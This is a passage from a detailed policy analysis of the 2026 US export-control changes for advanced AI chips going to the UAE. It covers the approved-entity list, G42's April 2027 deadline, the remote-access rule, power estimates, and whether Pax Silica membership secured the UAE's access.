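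The UAE's move from D:4 to A:5 would otherwise have ended the licence requirement for chips, which applied to the UAE through D:4 and exempted members of A:5. BIS kept the requirement in two ways. For the less powerful AI chips, it added the UAE by name to the regulation. For the most powerful, it stated in the rule's preamble that it would continue to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement against shipments to the UAE. The Biden administration had issued that rule, and the Trump administration had disowned it fourteen months earlier. Baker McKenzie (2026) noted that the requirement for these top chips rested on explanatory comments in the preamble, with no amendment to the regulation itself.

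The rule removed no licence requirement for AI chips for private Emirati companies that are not on the list, so headlines about licence-free chips for the UAE were misleading. BIS expected only about 50 fewer licence applications a year across all goods, and a saving of $950 in paperwork. Those figures greatly understate the change for buyers on the list, since one chip licence can cover thousands of processors.

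The rule also sets no limit on quantity. While G42's approval lasts, the November 2025 ceiling of 35,000 chips no longer seems to limit its imports. In practice, they depend on how many chips Nvidia can deliver, how many G42 can pay for and how many buildings have power.

### Who is on the list

| Buyer or user in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence? | STA for other goods? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
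| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
| State-owned companies, and contractors or grantees of agencies | No | No | May apply for approval |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | Ends 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
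| MGX | No | No | BIS intends to review its licence applications favourably |
| Other Emirati companies | No | No | May apply for approval |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese-headquartered company | No | No | Listing would not remove the licence requirement |

**Government agencies.** The approval covers "government agencies of the UAE", so an exporter does not need a licence if, for example, the Ministry of Interior orders a thousand GB300s for its own data centre. BIS did not specify which levels of government this includes, so it is unclear whether a department of a single emirate, such as Dubai Police, counts. An exporter would be wise to ask before shipping to one.

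**State-owned companies.** The agencies' approval does not cover state-owned companies, or contractors and grantees of government agencies. That excludes the national oil company, ADNOC, and the sovereign investor Mubadala. The state research institute that trains the Falcon models may or may not be covered, depending on whether BIS regards it as an agency or as a recipient of agency funding. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) warns companies not to infer anything about a state-linked business from the government's approval.

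G42 and Core42 are the only two Emirati companies on the list, and BIS approved them for chips alone. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* (2026) says that they cannot use STA, so G42 still needs a licence for items such as the controlled thermal cameras that Microsoft can import to guard its data centres. An American company's approval also extends to its subsidiaries, while G42's entry names only one, G42 Cloud Technology. Khazna, the G42 company that is building the campus, is not on the list, but that shouldn't matter as long as it supplies only the building and another company receives and uses the chips.

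The rule sets the expiry date as 6 April 2027, which is 270 days after 10 July 2026. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 10 April 2027 instead.

It is less clear what G42 must do by then. The preamble says the two companies will have to reapply if they "fail to become U.S. companies" in time. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS did not define the phrase. It could refer to where a company is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or who owns it, and for G42 these may point to different countries. Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026) takes it to mean having American headquarters. The note attached to the list is stricter than the preamble, because it says the approval "shall automatically expire" unless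 BIS gives notice and makes no exception for a company that has become American. G42 plans to become American-owned, but even then it would probably want BIS to publish a notice.

Eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, can bring chips into the UAE for their own use without a licence, and this permission has no end date. This favours the largest firms. Anthropic, in which MGX owns a stake, is not on the list, and neither are the smaller American cloud companies. They can apply, or rent from a company that BIS has already approved.

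BIS wrote in the preamble that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers. MGX must still apply for each transaction, and Morgan Lewis points out that the promise is not in the regulatory text. BIS could therefore drop it without amending the regulations. The published promise still puts MGX in a better position than most applicants.

Alibaba's cloud business in Dubai would need a licence to buy GB300s because it is not an approved entity. It would need one even if it were approved, because BIS applies a separate licence requirement to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that this requirement applies wherever the company is located (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*), so registering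 in a Dubai free zone would not remove it.

### Every end user has to be approved

A shipment is exempt from the licence requirement only if the "ultimate consignee" and all the "end users" are approved. The export regulations define the ultimate consignee as the main party abroad that receives the goods, and an end user as a person abroad who receives and ultimately uses them. They are often the same company, but a freight forwarder is neither. Egan and colleagues advise exporters to check every end user and not only the purchaser, who may just be paying for the goods.

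Suppose Core42 orders 2,000 chips and plans to install 500 at a private hospital group, which will run them itself. Core42 is approved and the hospital group is not, so the exporter needs a licence for at least the hospital group's share. The requirement also covers transfers within the UAE, so Core42 cannot avoid it by importing all 2,000 for itself and passing 500 on later. A ministry would face a similar problem if it bought servers and handed them to a state-owned telecoms company to operate.

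The arrangement works for now at Stargate UAE because G42, the likely owner of the chips, and OpenAI, their user, are both approved. After 6 April 2027, OpenAI's approval would continue, but a new delivery to G42 would need a licence if G42's approval had lapsed. The partners could respond by having OpenAI or Oracle receive the chips instead of G42. That would keep the cluster supplied but further limit the UAE's role to hosting American companies' chips.

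The approval concerns exports, re-exports and transfers, so chips already in the country should not be affected in the same way. G42 could presumably keep using the chips it had, but moving them to another company would require checking the rules again.

### Cloud customers

The July rule does not specify whether someone who rents a chip over the internet counts as its end user. A Dubai bank that rents GB300 time from Microsoft, for example, uses the chip in the everyday sense but never receives it. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations, and it took the same position in 2014. On that basis, the bank very likely does not need to be on the list. The opposite reading would make Microsoft's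 approval nearly useless, because all of its cloud customers would need approval too.

Until recently a Chinese company could rely on the same opinions, which made renting chips an attractive alternative to smuggling them. In May 2025 BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that the chips would train a model for a company headquartered in China and that the model was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but ordinary commercial rental remained lawful. Covington advised exporters to check for these uses before shipping.

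The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed the gap in November 2026 with an interim rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written. The press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule on 15 November, the day the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration, and the rule took effect on 19 November. The administration officially uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in such documents, and the term does not refer to a more advanced kind of system.

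Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. A rough calculation from Nvidia's published speeds puts that at about 750 H100s or 200 GB300s. Two hundred GB300s fill about three racks, so a Chinese developer could rent enough computing below the threshold for modest work, but far too little to train a leading model.

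Several details bear on the UAE:

- A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after its chips have arrived needs a licence at that point.
- Sites that share workloads as a single system count together. If G42 spreads the campus over several places and runs them as one, it cannot give each site its own allowance.
- Centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
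- Commercial recommender systems are exempt. ByteDance could rent any number of chips in Abu Dhabi to choose videos for its users, but would run into the threshold if it used them to train its Doubao models.

Approved entities are still subject to the new control. BIS stated in July that its list of approved entities does not override the regulations on end uses and end users, and it placed the new control among those regulations. Core42 or Microsoft would therefore need a licence to host a large Chinese customer. American law thus answers much of the question that the Pax Silica texts leave open about Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi.

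Parts of the rule may still change. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "contestable".

The November rule also left some doubt about whether the most powerful chips still need a licence in the UAE. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, on which it had relied in July to keep those chips under licence there. In its summary, BIS named five countries that will newly need licences (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) "in addition to the current license requirements", but did not mention the UAE. BIS announced no relaxation for the UAE, and it would make little sense to free the best chips for every buyer in Dubai while keeping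 weaker ones under licence. The approved list almost certainly still governs both. An exporter with an unlisted customer should still read the amended regulation closely rather than treat the UAE's absence from the summary as permission.

### How a company gets approved

A company that wants to join the list sends BIS a request for an advisory opinion. It can ask for approval to receive chips, to use STA, or both. The secretary of commerce decides within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to inform the company and, if the secretary approves, to start adding it to the list. The rule does not specify what happens if the secretary misses the deadline.

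The Defense Department, which BIS consults on ordinary licences, has no stated role in this procedure. The choice of officials makes approval faster but also more political, because a cabinet member weighing a company's request will know what else Washington wants from Abu Dhabi at the time.

BIS has said it will judge each request by American national security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's ability to comply with the rules and its record of doing so. It has said little about what applicants should send. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process "undefined" because the regulation applicants must follow was not written for such requests. Latham & Watkins suggest including documents on the company's compliance programme and structure, and a description of how it will use the items.

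The list had not grown by 26 August, according to the copy in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026). That was less than seven weeks after the rule took effect, too soon to tell much about how generous BIS will be. Companies can also apply for an ordinary licence without being on the list, which may suit a business that needs only one shipment.

Approval can also help investors. Some foreign buyers of sensitive American companies must notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States in advance, and eligibility for STA can remove that duty. Morgan Lewis concludes that, of the Emirati names on the list, only the government itself seems to benefit, since G42 and Core42 do not have STA. This advantage is narrow, but it is more concrete than anything the Pax Silica Declaration contains on investment.

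BIS can quickly withdraw the access it grants. The rule took effect without the usual public comment period, under an exemption for export controls, and BIS could remove a company the same way. Squire Patton Boggs describes the arrangement as resting on decisions about named companies that BIS can revise at any time.

### How many chips, and how much power

Electricity use gives a sense of scale. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72, and Schneider Electric, which makes power and cooling equipment, has published a data-centre design that allows up to 142 kilowatts per rack. That is just under 2 kilowatts per chip, including the rack's other electronics but not the building's cooling. A round figure of 2 kilowatts per chip for everything is therefore probably a little low for the Gulf.

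| Chips | Power at 2 kW each | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 (G42's authorisation of November 2025) | 70 MW | 7% of Stargate UAE's planned gigawatt |
| 100,000 (G42's reported yearly share) | 200 MW | The first two buildings on the campus |
| 500,000 (the reported yearly total) | 1 GW | All of Stargate UAE |
| 2.5 million | 5 GW | The whole campus as planned |

At 2.5 kilowatts a chip, which allows more for cooling, G42's 35,000 chips would draw about 88 megawatts and the 500,000 would draw 1.25 gigawatts. The Commerce Department may have counted modules rather than individual processors, because Nvidia uses the name GB300 both for a module that carries two AI processors and for systems built from those modules. If the department meant 35,000 modules, their 70,000 processors would draw about 140 megawatts at 2 kilowatts each. Most coverage has assumed that it meant individual processors,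 which seems more likely.

Either way, the chips authorised in November 2025 would fill only about a third of the 200 megawatts that Khazna has just finished building. Imports at the reported rate of 500,000 chips a year would fill Stargate UAE in twelve months and the entire campus in five years. The UAE has nowhere near enough buildings for that, so even without licensing limits, the pace of construction would keep imports well below that rate for the next year or two.

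Deliveries are hard to count because neither government appears to have published a running total since the UAE's ambassador confirmed the first batch in May 2026. Public statements don't make clear whether Microsoft's chips overlap with that batch or are additional to it. Most of the chips meant for Stargate UAE were probably not yet in use by early December, as the first campus buildings were still being commissioned. Nagraj reported that Khazna was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, one of the smaller emirates, which could hold another 50,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each.

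One large purchase has come from a company outside the list. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (August 2026) reported an expansion by Aleria, an Abu Dhabi AI company, that includes systems from Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after the GB300. The headline describes the chips as deployed, but the expansion also includes a new data centre in the United States, so some of them may only be planned, or may never go to the UAE. Aleria was not an approved entity that month, and while it remains unlisted, any advanced chips it receives in the UAE need a licence. If it gets one, that would show that the old route still works for a buyer other than G42.

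The date 6 April 2027 matters more to G42 than the chip count so far. Work on the next phase of Stargate UAE is only beginning, so about 800 of its 1,000 megawatts will come into use well after that date. At 2 kilowatts per chip, those 800 megawatts could power about 400,000 chips, and G42 would have to import nearly all of them under whatever terms BIS sets next.

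## Whether membership brought the UAE its chips

The UAE joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and six months later BIS let the UAE's government and its main AI company import advanced chips without a licence. Nobody has shown that, without joining, the UAE would have got this access later, on worse terms or not at all, so the order of events doesn't establish that membership brought the access.

The claim also has three versions. Membership might be necessary, so that countries outside the coalition cannot get the chips. It might be sufficient, so that any country that signs gets them. Or it might be one of several signals that made American officials more willing to agree. Other countries' experience counts heavily against the first two versions. The third is harder to test because almost any outcome is compatible with it.

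### Chips without membership

Membership cannot have led to the authorisation of G42's 35,000 GB300s, because the Commerce Department granted it on 19 November 2025, eight weeks before the UAE signed and about three weeks before Pax Silica existed. The first batch of advanced chips whose delivery the Emirati ambassador confirmed arrived in May 2026, two months before the July rule, so it presumably came under that authorisation or another individual licence. At most, membership could have sped up that delivery or helped to bring about the July rule.

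On the day the department authorised the UAE's chips, it gave Saudi Arabia's Humain the same allowance, and Saudi Arabia did not join Pax Silica. This is evidence against the
view that the department approved the UAE's chips in expectation of its signature. The American and Emirati governments were plausibly already discussing Pax Silica in November, since an Emirati delegation attended the launch in December.

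Saudi Arabia was probably still outside the coalition in early December. It is not among the 21 members named in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* in June 2026, but the article also gives the total as 24, so its list may be incomplete. Saudi Arabia is also not among the ten signatories Combs lists for the San Francisco Declaration in November, but that meeting was for founders and early members.

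Staying out of Pax Silica has not obviously hurt Humain. In October 2026 it announced plans with Nvidia to deploy about 27,000 processors, with larger deployments from mid-2027, according to Hancock. Those 27,000 would fit within the 2025 allowance, so the plan does not prove that Washington has approved anything new for a non-member. Humain is still far short of the 600,000 Nvidia chips that, on the day of the authorisation, it said it wanted.

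China is the most extreme example of a non-member receiving approvals after Pax Silica began. The Commerce Department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to House committee figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The total is about 25 times G42's allowance. The chips were very probably weaker than the GB300, and not all of them may have been delivered. But Tencent's approval shows that membership is not a general requirement for buying American AI chips.

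Membership does not seem necessary even for the better treatment the UAE received in July, when it moved into Country Group A:5. BIS put India in that group in 2018, more than seven years before Pax Silica existed.

The Emiratis also used India as their model. Sheikh Tahnoon and other officials had lobbied for chips for years, and they approached the White House directly after the Iran war began, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*. They pointed to the trade benefits India had gained after the United States made it a Major Defense Partner in 2016. The UAE received the same title in 2024, when India was the only other country to hold it, and both countries reached A:5 about two years after their designation. That is a closer match than Pax Silica membership offers, though two cases are weak evidence of a pattern, and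 India had the stronger technical claim because it had joined three of the four international export-control regimes by 2018.

### Membership without chips

Qatar signed the Pax Silica Declaration two days before the UAE but waited ten months for a chip deal, which suggests that signing was not enough to gain access like the UAE's. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), dated 23 November, sets out an American promise to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. The conditions cover physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance.

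The deal offers Israel and Qatar far more chips than the UAE was approved for in 2025. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) contrasts it with the 35,000 chips that the United States approved that year for each of the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Since July, however, the UAE's approved buyers have needed no licence and have had no published ceiling. That month the UAE became the first Arab country to enter country group A:5, according to Ata's *Major US boost for UAE* (2026). The department announced no such exemption for Qatar and no change in its country group. The two Gulf states that signed in the same week therefore ended the year with quite different rights, and Qatar, though a member, had not received the upgrade, and neither had Saudi Arabia.

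Singapore, a founding member, is an even clearer counterexample. On 15 November 2026, it signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to protect sensitive technology. The same day, BIS named it as one of five countries that would newly need licences for the most powerful chips. BIS was worried about Chinese customers of data centres in the region. The requirement made Singapore's access harder, though it did not amount to a refusal.

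Israel, another founder, is a less useful comparison. On 30 November Nvidia said its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its processors there by 2030. But Israel's country group had already exempted it from the 2023 licence requirement that applied to the UAE, so its access doesn't depend on having joined.

### The reasons BIS gave in July

BIS gave its reasons in the rule's preamble, published in the Federal Register, and did not mention Pax Silica there or in its press release. A reason that already applied in 2025 cannot by itself explain why BIS acted in July 2026.

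| Reason BIS gave | When it began | New since the UAE signed? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work against Iran and the armed groups it supports | Decades ago | No |
| The UAE's role as a logistics hub and the largest US trading partner in the Middle East | Years ago | No |
| Emirati investment in the United States, worth over $1 trillion | Mostly before 2026 | No |
| Emirati export controls, with a BIS officer posted in the country | Before 2026 | No |
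| Major Defense Partner status | September 2024 | No |
| The technology deal between the two governments | May 2025 | No |
| The UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury | February 2026 | Yes |

The war is the only new factor, which fits the Wall Street Journal's account of when the Emiratis went to the White House. The Reuters report *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the decision to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy towards Iran.

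The war explains the upgrade to A:5 better than it explains the chips. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the UAE's new status by citing the military partnership and the Emirati commitment to preventing diversion. It introduced the chip permission separately, with the words "in addition", and based it on the framework of May 2025. The permission therefore looks like the United States carrying out the 2025 bargain, though the war probably affected when it was granted and perhaps how generous it was.

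BIS's omission of Pax Silica in July is good evidence that membership was not a formal criterion, but only weak evidence that no official took it into account. BIS belongs to the Commerce Department and the coalition is a State Department project, so BIS officials had little reason to mention it. The same division appears in Qatar's case. The Commerce Department traced Qatar's chip deal to President Trump's May 2025 economic agreement with the country and didn't mention Pax Silica. That same Monday, Secretary of State Marco Rubio co-chaired a dialogue with Qatar's prime minister, where the American side welcomed Qatar's signing of the Declaration and growing cooperation in advanced computing, according to Gulf Times' *A partnership scales new heights* (2026).

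Officials can also leave their real reasons out of public statements. Some members of Congress suspect that financial ties between Sheikh Tahnoon and President Trump influenced the decision. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California said it "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House has denied any conflict of interest. If the suspicion were right, the ties would help explain the decision, and there would be less reason to attribute it to either Pax Silica membership or the stated reasons.

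### The AI Acceleration Partnership

The framework that BIS cited is the basis of the bilateral US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Unlike the Declaration, it provides for the UAE to get chips in exchange for investment and safeguards. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, an American think tank, told Hancock that existing agreements between governments underpin Nvidia's arrangements with both G42 and Humain. That would explain why companies from a member country and a non-member country got the same allowance in 2025.

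Qatar now has something similar. During a visit to Washington in November, it signed an AI partnership meant to ease access to advanced technology and encourage investment in both directions, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* (2026). Qatar would hardly have needed a separate agreement ten months after signing Pax Silica if membership already provided these things.

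The partnership and the coalition overlap in one respect, because Helberg runs Pax Silica and also speaks for the American side on the partnership. Asked about the UAE, he told The National that the war had made the partnership's work "even more meaningful", and he praised the Emiratis' courage. Good relations with him in one forum may well help a country in the other. But the reasons he gave for valuing the UAE were the bilateral relationship and the country's conduct during the war.

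### What officials say membership adds

Two weeks after the UAE signed, an interviewer asked Helberg what members had signed up for and could expect to get. His answer, in the transcript of Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), covered talks on which technologies and infrastructure count as sensitive, measures against dumping, and joint projects in industry and logistics. He did not promise chips, but he said the administration wanted "everyone on the American stack" and was looking for ways to export more without leaks. Asked about partners that had also done business with China, he described a policy of "trust but verify". On that account, a country that signs still has to earn access through what it does afterwards.

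Emirati officials describe it in much the same way. *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026), written nine days before the July rule, called joining a "natural next step" in decades of technology cooperation. Almheiri, the UAE's commercial attaché in the United States, had every reason to promote membership, but placed it within the larger $1.4 trillion economic framework and said there were no shortcuts to trust. Saeed Al Hajeri, the minister who signed the Declaration, attributed the July upgrade to the strength of the UAE's export controls and compliance, and did not mention Pax Silica in the remarks Ata reported.

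Washington may have learned little about the UAE from its signature. A commitment is good evidence of reliability when an unreliable partner would be unwilling to make it. The Declaration forbids nothing and names no Chinese company, and Kazakhstan signed it shortly before joining a rival Chinese-led organisation. Taking part in a war against Iran demanded far more of the UAE. If American officials became more confident in the UAE during 2026, the war was probably a bigger reason than the signature.

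The signing and the chips most likely have a common cause. The UAE's money, energy and military ties made it attractive both as a member and as a customer, and the American and Emirati governments had been building that relationship since well before January. The UAE would probably have received something close to the July rule without signing. Refusing an American invitation might have hurt its chances, because it would have raised doubts about Abu Dhabi's intentions just as BIS was weighing the UAE's status. A comparison with Saudi Arabia does little to settle the question, because it is not publicly known whether Washington invited Saudi Arabia.

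### Evidence that would change this assessment

The most direct evidence would be an American document that treats membership as a criterion, such as a BIS regulation that gives Pax Silica signatories easier terms as a group. A memo showing that the State Department used the UAE's membership to argue for the July upgrade would also count, though such memos rarely become public quickly. The State Department could make that kind of argument when companies are considered for the UAE's approved list, because the secretary of commerce must consult the secretary of state before adding one.

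Licensing times would also help show whether membership mattered. If BIS processed applications for Qatar faster after January 2026 than comparable ones for Saudi Arabia, membership would be a plausible explanation, although Qatar's other dealings with Washington would complicate the comparison. Outsiders cannot check this because BIS does not normally publish decisions on individual applications.

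Future decisions may show more clearly whether membership affects access to chips. G42's approval expires in April 2027, and BIS will have to give reasons if it extends it. The State Department could also expel Kazakhstan from the coalition, and any change in that country's access to chips afterwards might be informative. The best test would be Saudi Arabia joining. If BIS then moved it into A:5 within months, with no new defence or investment agreement to account for the change, the case that membership brings chips would be much stronger than the UAE's own history makes it.

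## What Emirati companies must do to be trusted

American officials call the UAE's approved companies trusted, but they have not published a test for trust. In the July rule, BIS wrote that it wanted to ease access for "trusted entities in the UAE", according to the Federal Register text, and did not define them. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, came closer to an explanation in January 2026. He described "a journey of over two years" in which G42 built up a track record with American partners, in a remark that the UAE Embassy quotes. On that account, trust depends on what Americans have seen a company do, and they have mostly looked at four things:

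- whose equipment the company uses
- who owns it
- who its customers are
- who can inspect it

Some of these conditions are harder to check than others. An engineer can look for Huawei servers by walking through a data centre, and lawyers can trace most shareholders. Customers are harder to check, because a company registered in Singapore may be renting chips for someone in Shanghai. Trust therefore depends largely on how far outsiders can inspect the Emirati company's records.

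### Two kinds of diversion

Physical diversion means moving the chips themselves. A dealer might buy servers for a data centre in Abu Dhabi and ship them to China through a third country. Inspectors can detect this by checking serial numbers against delivery records. A full rack of GB300s weighs more than a tonne, so it is hard to steal unnoticed, although a thief could remove single trays.

According to Morrison Foerster, the July rule suggests that BIS's officer in the UAE and the agency's work with the Emirati authorities reduce the risk of diversion. They probably do reduce the risk of physical diversion, at least at a few large sites where the buyer is known.

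In remote diversion, an excluded customer uses a chip over the internet while it stays in Abu Dhabi, so an inspector who counted the racks would find nothing missing. Detecting this requires knowing who is behind each account and roughly what the account is running. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, which would stand out in usage records, but many small jobs spread over several accounts would be much harder to spot.

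Chris McGuire, who worked on chip export controls in the Biden White House, warned in July that the UAE would become "a back door for China", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). BIS's November rule on large rentals has since made such access harder, but it applies only if the supplier knows that the customer has its headquarters in China. A supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking, because the export regulations count awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge, according to Morgan Lewis. But a customer that hides its Chinese headquarters well could still deceive an honest supplier.

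### The break with Huawei

Until 2023 G42 worked with both Chinese and American companies. Its data centres ran on Huawei equipment, it had set up a large COVID-19 testing centre with the Chinese genomics company BGI, and it owned about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. It also had agreements with Microsoft and OpenAI.

A Wall Street Journal investigation published on 19 July 2026 described how this changed. The Belarusian news site Nasha Niva summarized it in detail in *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American super-technologies*. According to that summary, Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, visited Abu Dhabi in the spring of 2023 and told Sheikh Tahnoon that the UAE would have to choose between American and Chinese technology. In June, American officials gave the sheikh a list of demands, which he accepted. They included an independent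 audit to confirm that G42 had broken with its Chinese partners.

G42 announced its choice that December, when Xiao told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides" (Confino, 2023). He said the company would phase out purchases from Huawei. He also gave a commercial reason, that Chinese companies were not the leaders in AI. According to the Journal, G42 later removed $150 million worth of Huawei equipment. Microsoft soon invested ten times that amount in the company, so the choice made business sense even without a political reason.

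The CIA had meanwhile sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi to judge whether Washington could trust G42. Xiao told him that Americans could have access to its data centres and staff. When American intelligence contradicted something Xiao had promised, Gannon informally told him or Emirati officials, and the problem soon disappeared.

This detail suggests that G42 corrected what the Americans objected to. But it also means that Xiao's early assurances were incomplete, and that G42 learned which of its Chinese dealings the Americans had found and, by implication, which they had not. A surprise audit with the same result would have been stronger evidence.

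G42's exit from its Chinese investments is less clear-cut than the removal of equipment. Il Foglio describes the company as selling its holdings from 2024, but Bloomberg reported in July of that year that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking on G42's China fund. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan staff report by Senate Banking Democrats from June 2026, treats the move as a possible attempt to hide G42's ties to Beijing. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42, oversees the business network that includes Lunate. The transfer therefore separated G42 from the Chinese companies on paper, and perhaps in daily business, but did little to reduce his financial interest in China.

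### Microsoft's investment

Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024 came with a seat on G42's board and a binding security framework, drawn up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 moved computing work onto Microsoft's cloud and gave Microsoft the right to audit how it used Microsoft's technology.

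Audit rights let an American company check G42's promises from inside. A board seat is less useful for this because directors see budgets, strategy and large contracts, but not login records. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in G42 keeping its access to American technology, so it may inspect G42 less strictly than a government would.

The argument in Washington continued after the investment. In June 2024 officials from both camps met at Sheikh Tahnoon's estate in Virginia, where Xiao gave a presentation on the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. He warned that its work could soon threaten America's lead if the United States did not cooperate with G42. Some officials agreed and others did not, and they argued about it in front of the Emiratis. DeepSeek's success seven months later made the warning seem more credible. Xiao's knowledge of Chinese AI was useful to the Americans but was also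 one reason some of them distrusted him.

G42 had replaced equipment and taken an American investor, but this was evidently not enough to overcome American scepticism in 2025. After the May framework, some American officials wanted to avoid selling chips directly to the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Middle East Eye's *US officials do not want to sell advanced AI chips*. The first licence that autumn included no chips for G42, according to a Bloomberg report also cited by Middle East Eye. G42 had announced its break with Huawei almost two years earlier.

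### The compliance system and American monitoring

G42 got its own authorisation in November 2025. In its statement, G42 (2025) said it would govern its use of the chips through a compliance system it had created, the Regulated Technology Environment, which it described as "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. The statement does not list the system's controls or name an outside auditor. Morgan Lewis writes that certain Emirati companies have built frameworks to meet enhanced American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion. These frameworks presumably include G42's system.

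Such a system would have to control a chip throughout its life. The operator would record each server on arrival, limit who can enter the building, check who owns a customer before opening an account, and log what the account uses. The weakness is that the operator does all of this itself and loses revenue whenever it turns a customer away.

American monitoring is meant to deal with that problem. In February 2026 Helberg told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture". This system would let American policymakers confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in the UAE in breach of export rules, according to TNW, which cites the business news site AGBI. Helberg called it "unprecedented" and said it might spread across the coalition. G42 had already used the phrase "common operating picture" in its November statement, so the two sides had probably agreed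 on the idea before G42 built the system.

On 23 February G42 announced an Assurance Compute Framework as part of its work with the State Department on Pax Silica. Senate Banking Democrats object that this lets G42 shape standards it will have to meet itself. The worry is reasonable, and how serious it is depends on details that neither side has made public.

Trust depends partly on what the Americans can see. With direct access to usage logs, an analyst could notice an unfamiliar customer running a thousand chips for a month and ask who it was. If G42 sends only summaries, the analyst has to rely on G42's description of its own customers.

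The other is how much of the UAE's computing the system covers. Helberg spoke of clusters that G42 owns. His description does not cover chips that Emirati ministries and the armed forces import for themselves. Letting American officials watch what its security services compute would be a large concession for the UAE.

### What "becoming a US company" could mean

G42 began exploring its options almost as soon as BIS set the April 2027 deadline for it to become an American company. In mid-July it was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In early September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars, as covered in Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026).

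According to TNW's summary of another Bloomberg report that month, G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. The options included bringing in an American majority shareholder or setting up a new company in the United States. G42 had made no final decision, and a representative said the company did not comment on confidential discussions. G42 had apparently announced no deal by early December.

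Depending on which test BIS applies, Abu Dhabi would keep very different amounts of power.

| Possible test | What G42 would have to do | What Abu Dhabi could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Put an American-registered company at the top of the group | All the shares, and the right to choose the board and chief executive |
| Headquarters | Move senior managers and their decisions to the United States | All the shares, and the right to choose the board |
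| Majority ownership | Sell more than half of the shares to Americans | Just under half of the shares, plus any vetoes in the sale agreement |
| Control | Sell a majority and give up those vetoes | Dividends and a minority vote |

Incorporation is the easiest test to pass. G42 registered a subsidiary, G42 USA, in Delaware in January 2025, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 to expand in US as UAE continues AI push* (2025). Eighteen months later BIS still classed G42 as a UAE-based company, so an American subsidiary is not enough. An American parent might be enough, because the export regulations already define a "U.S. person" to include any company organised under American law, whoever owns it. But BIS wrote "U.S. companies" in the July rule and may have meant something stricter.

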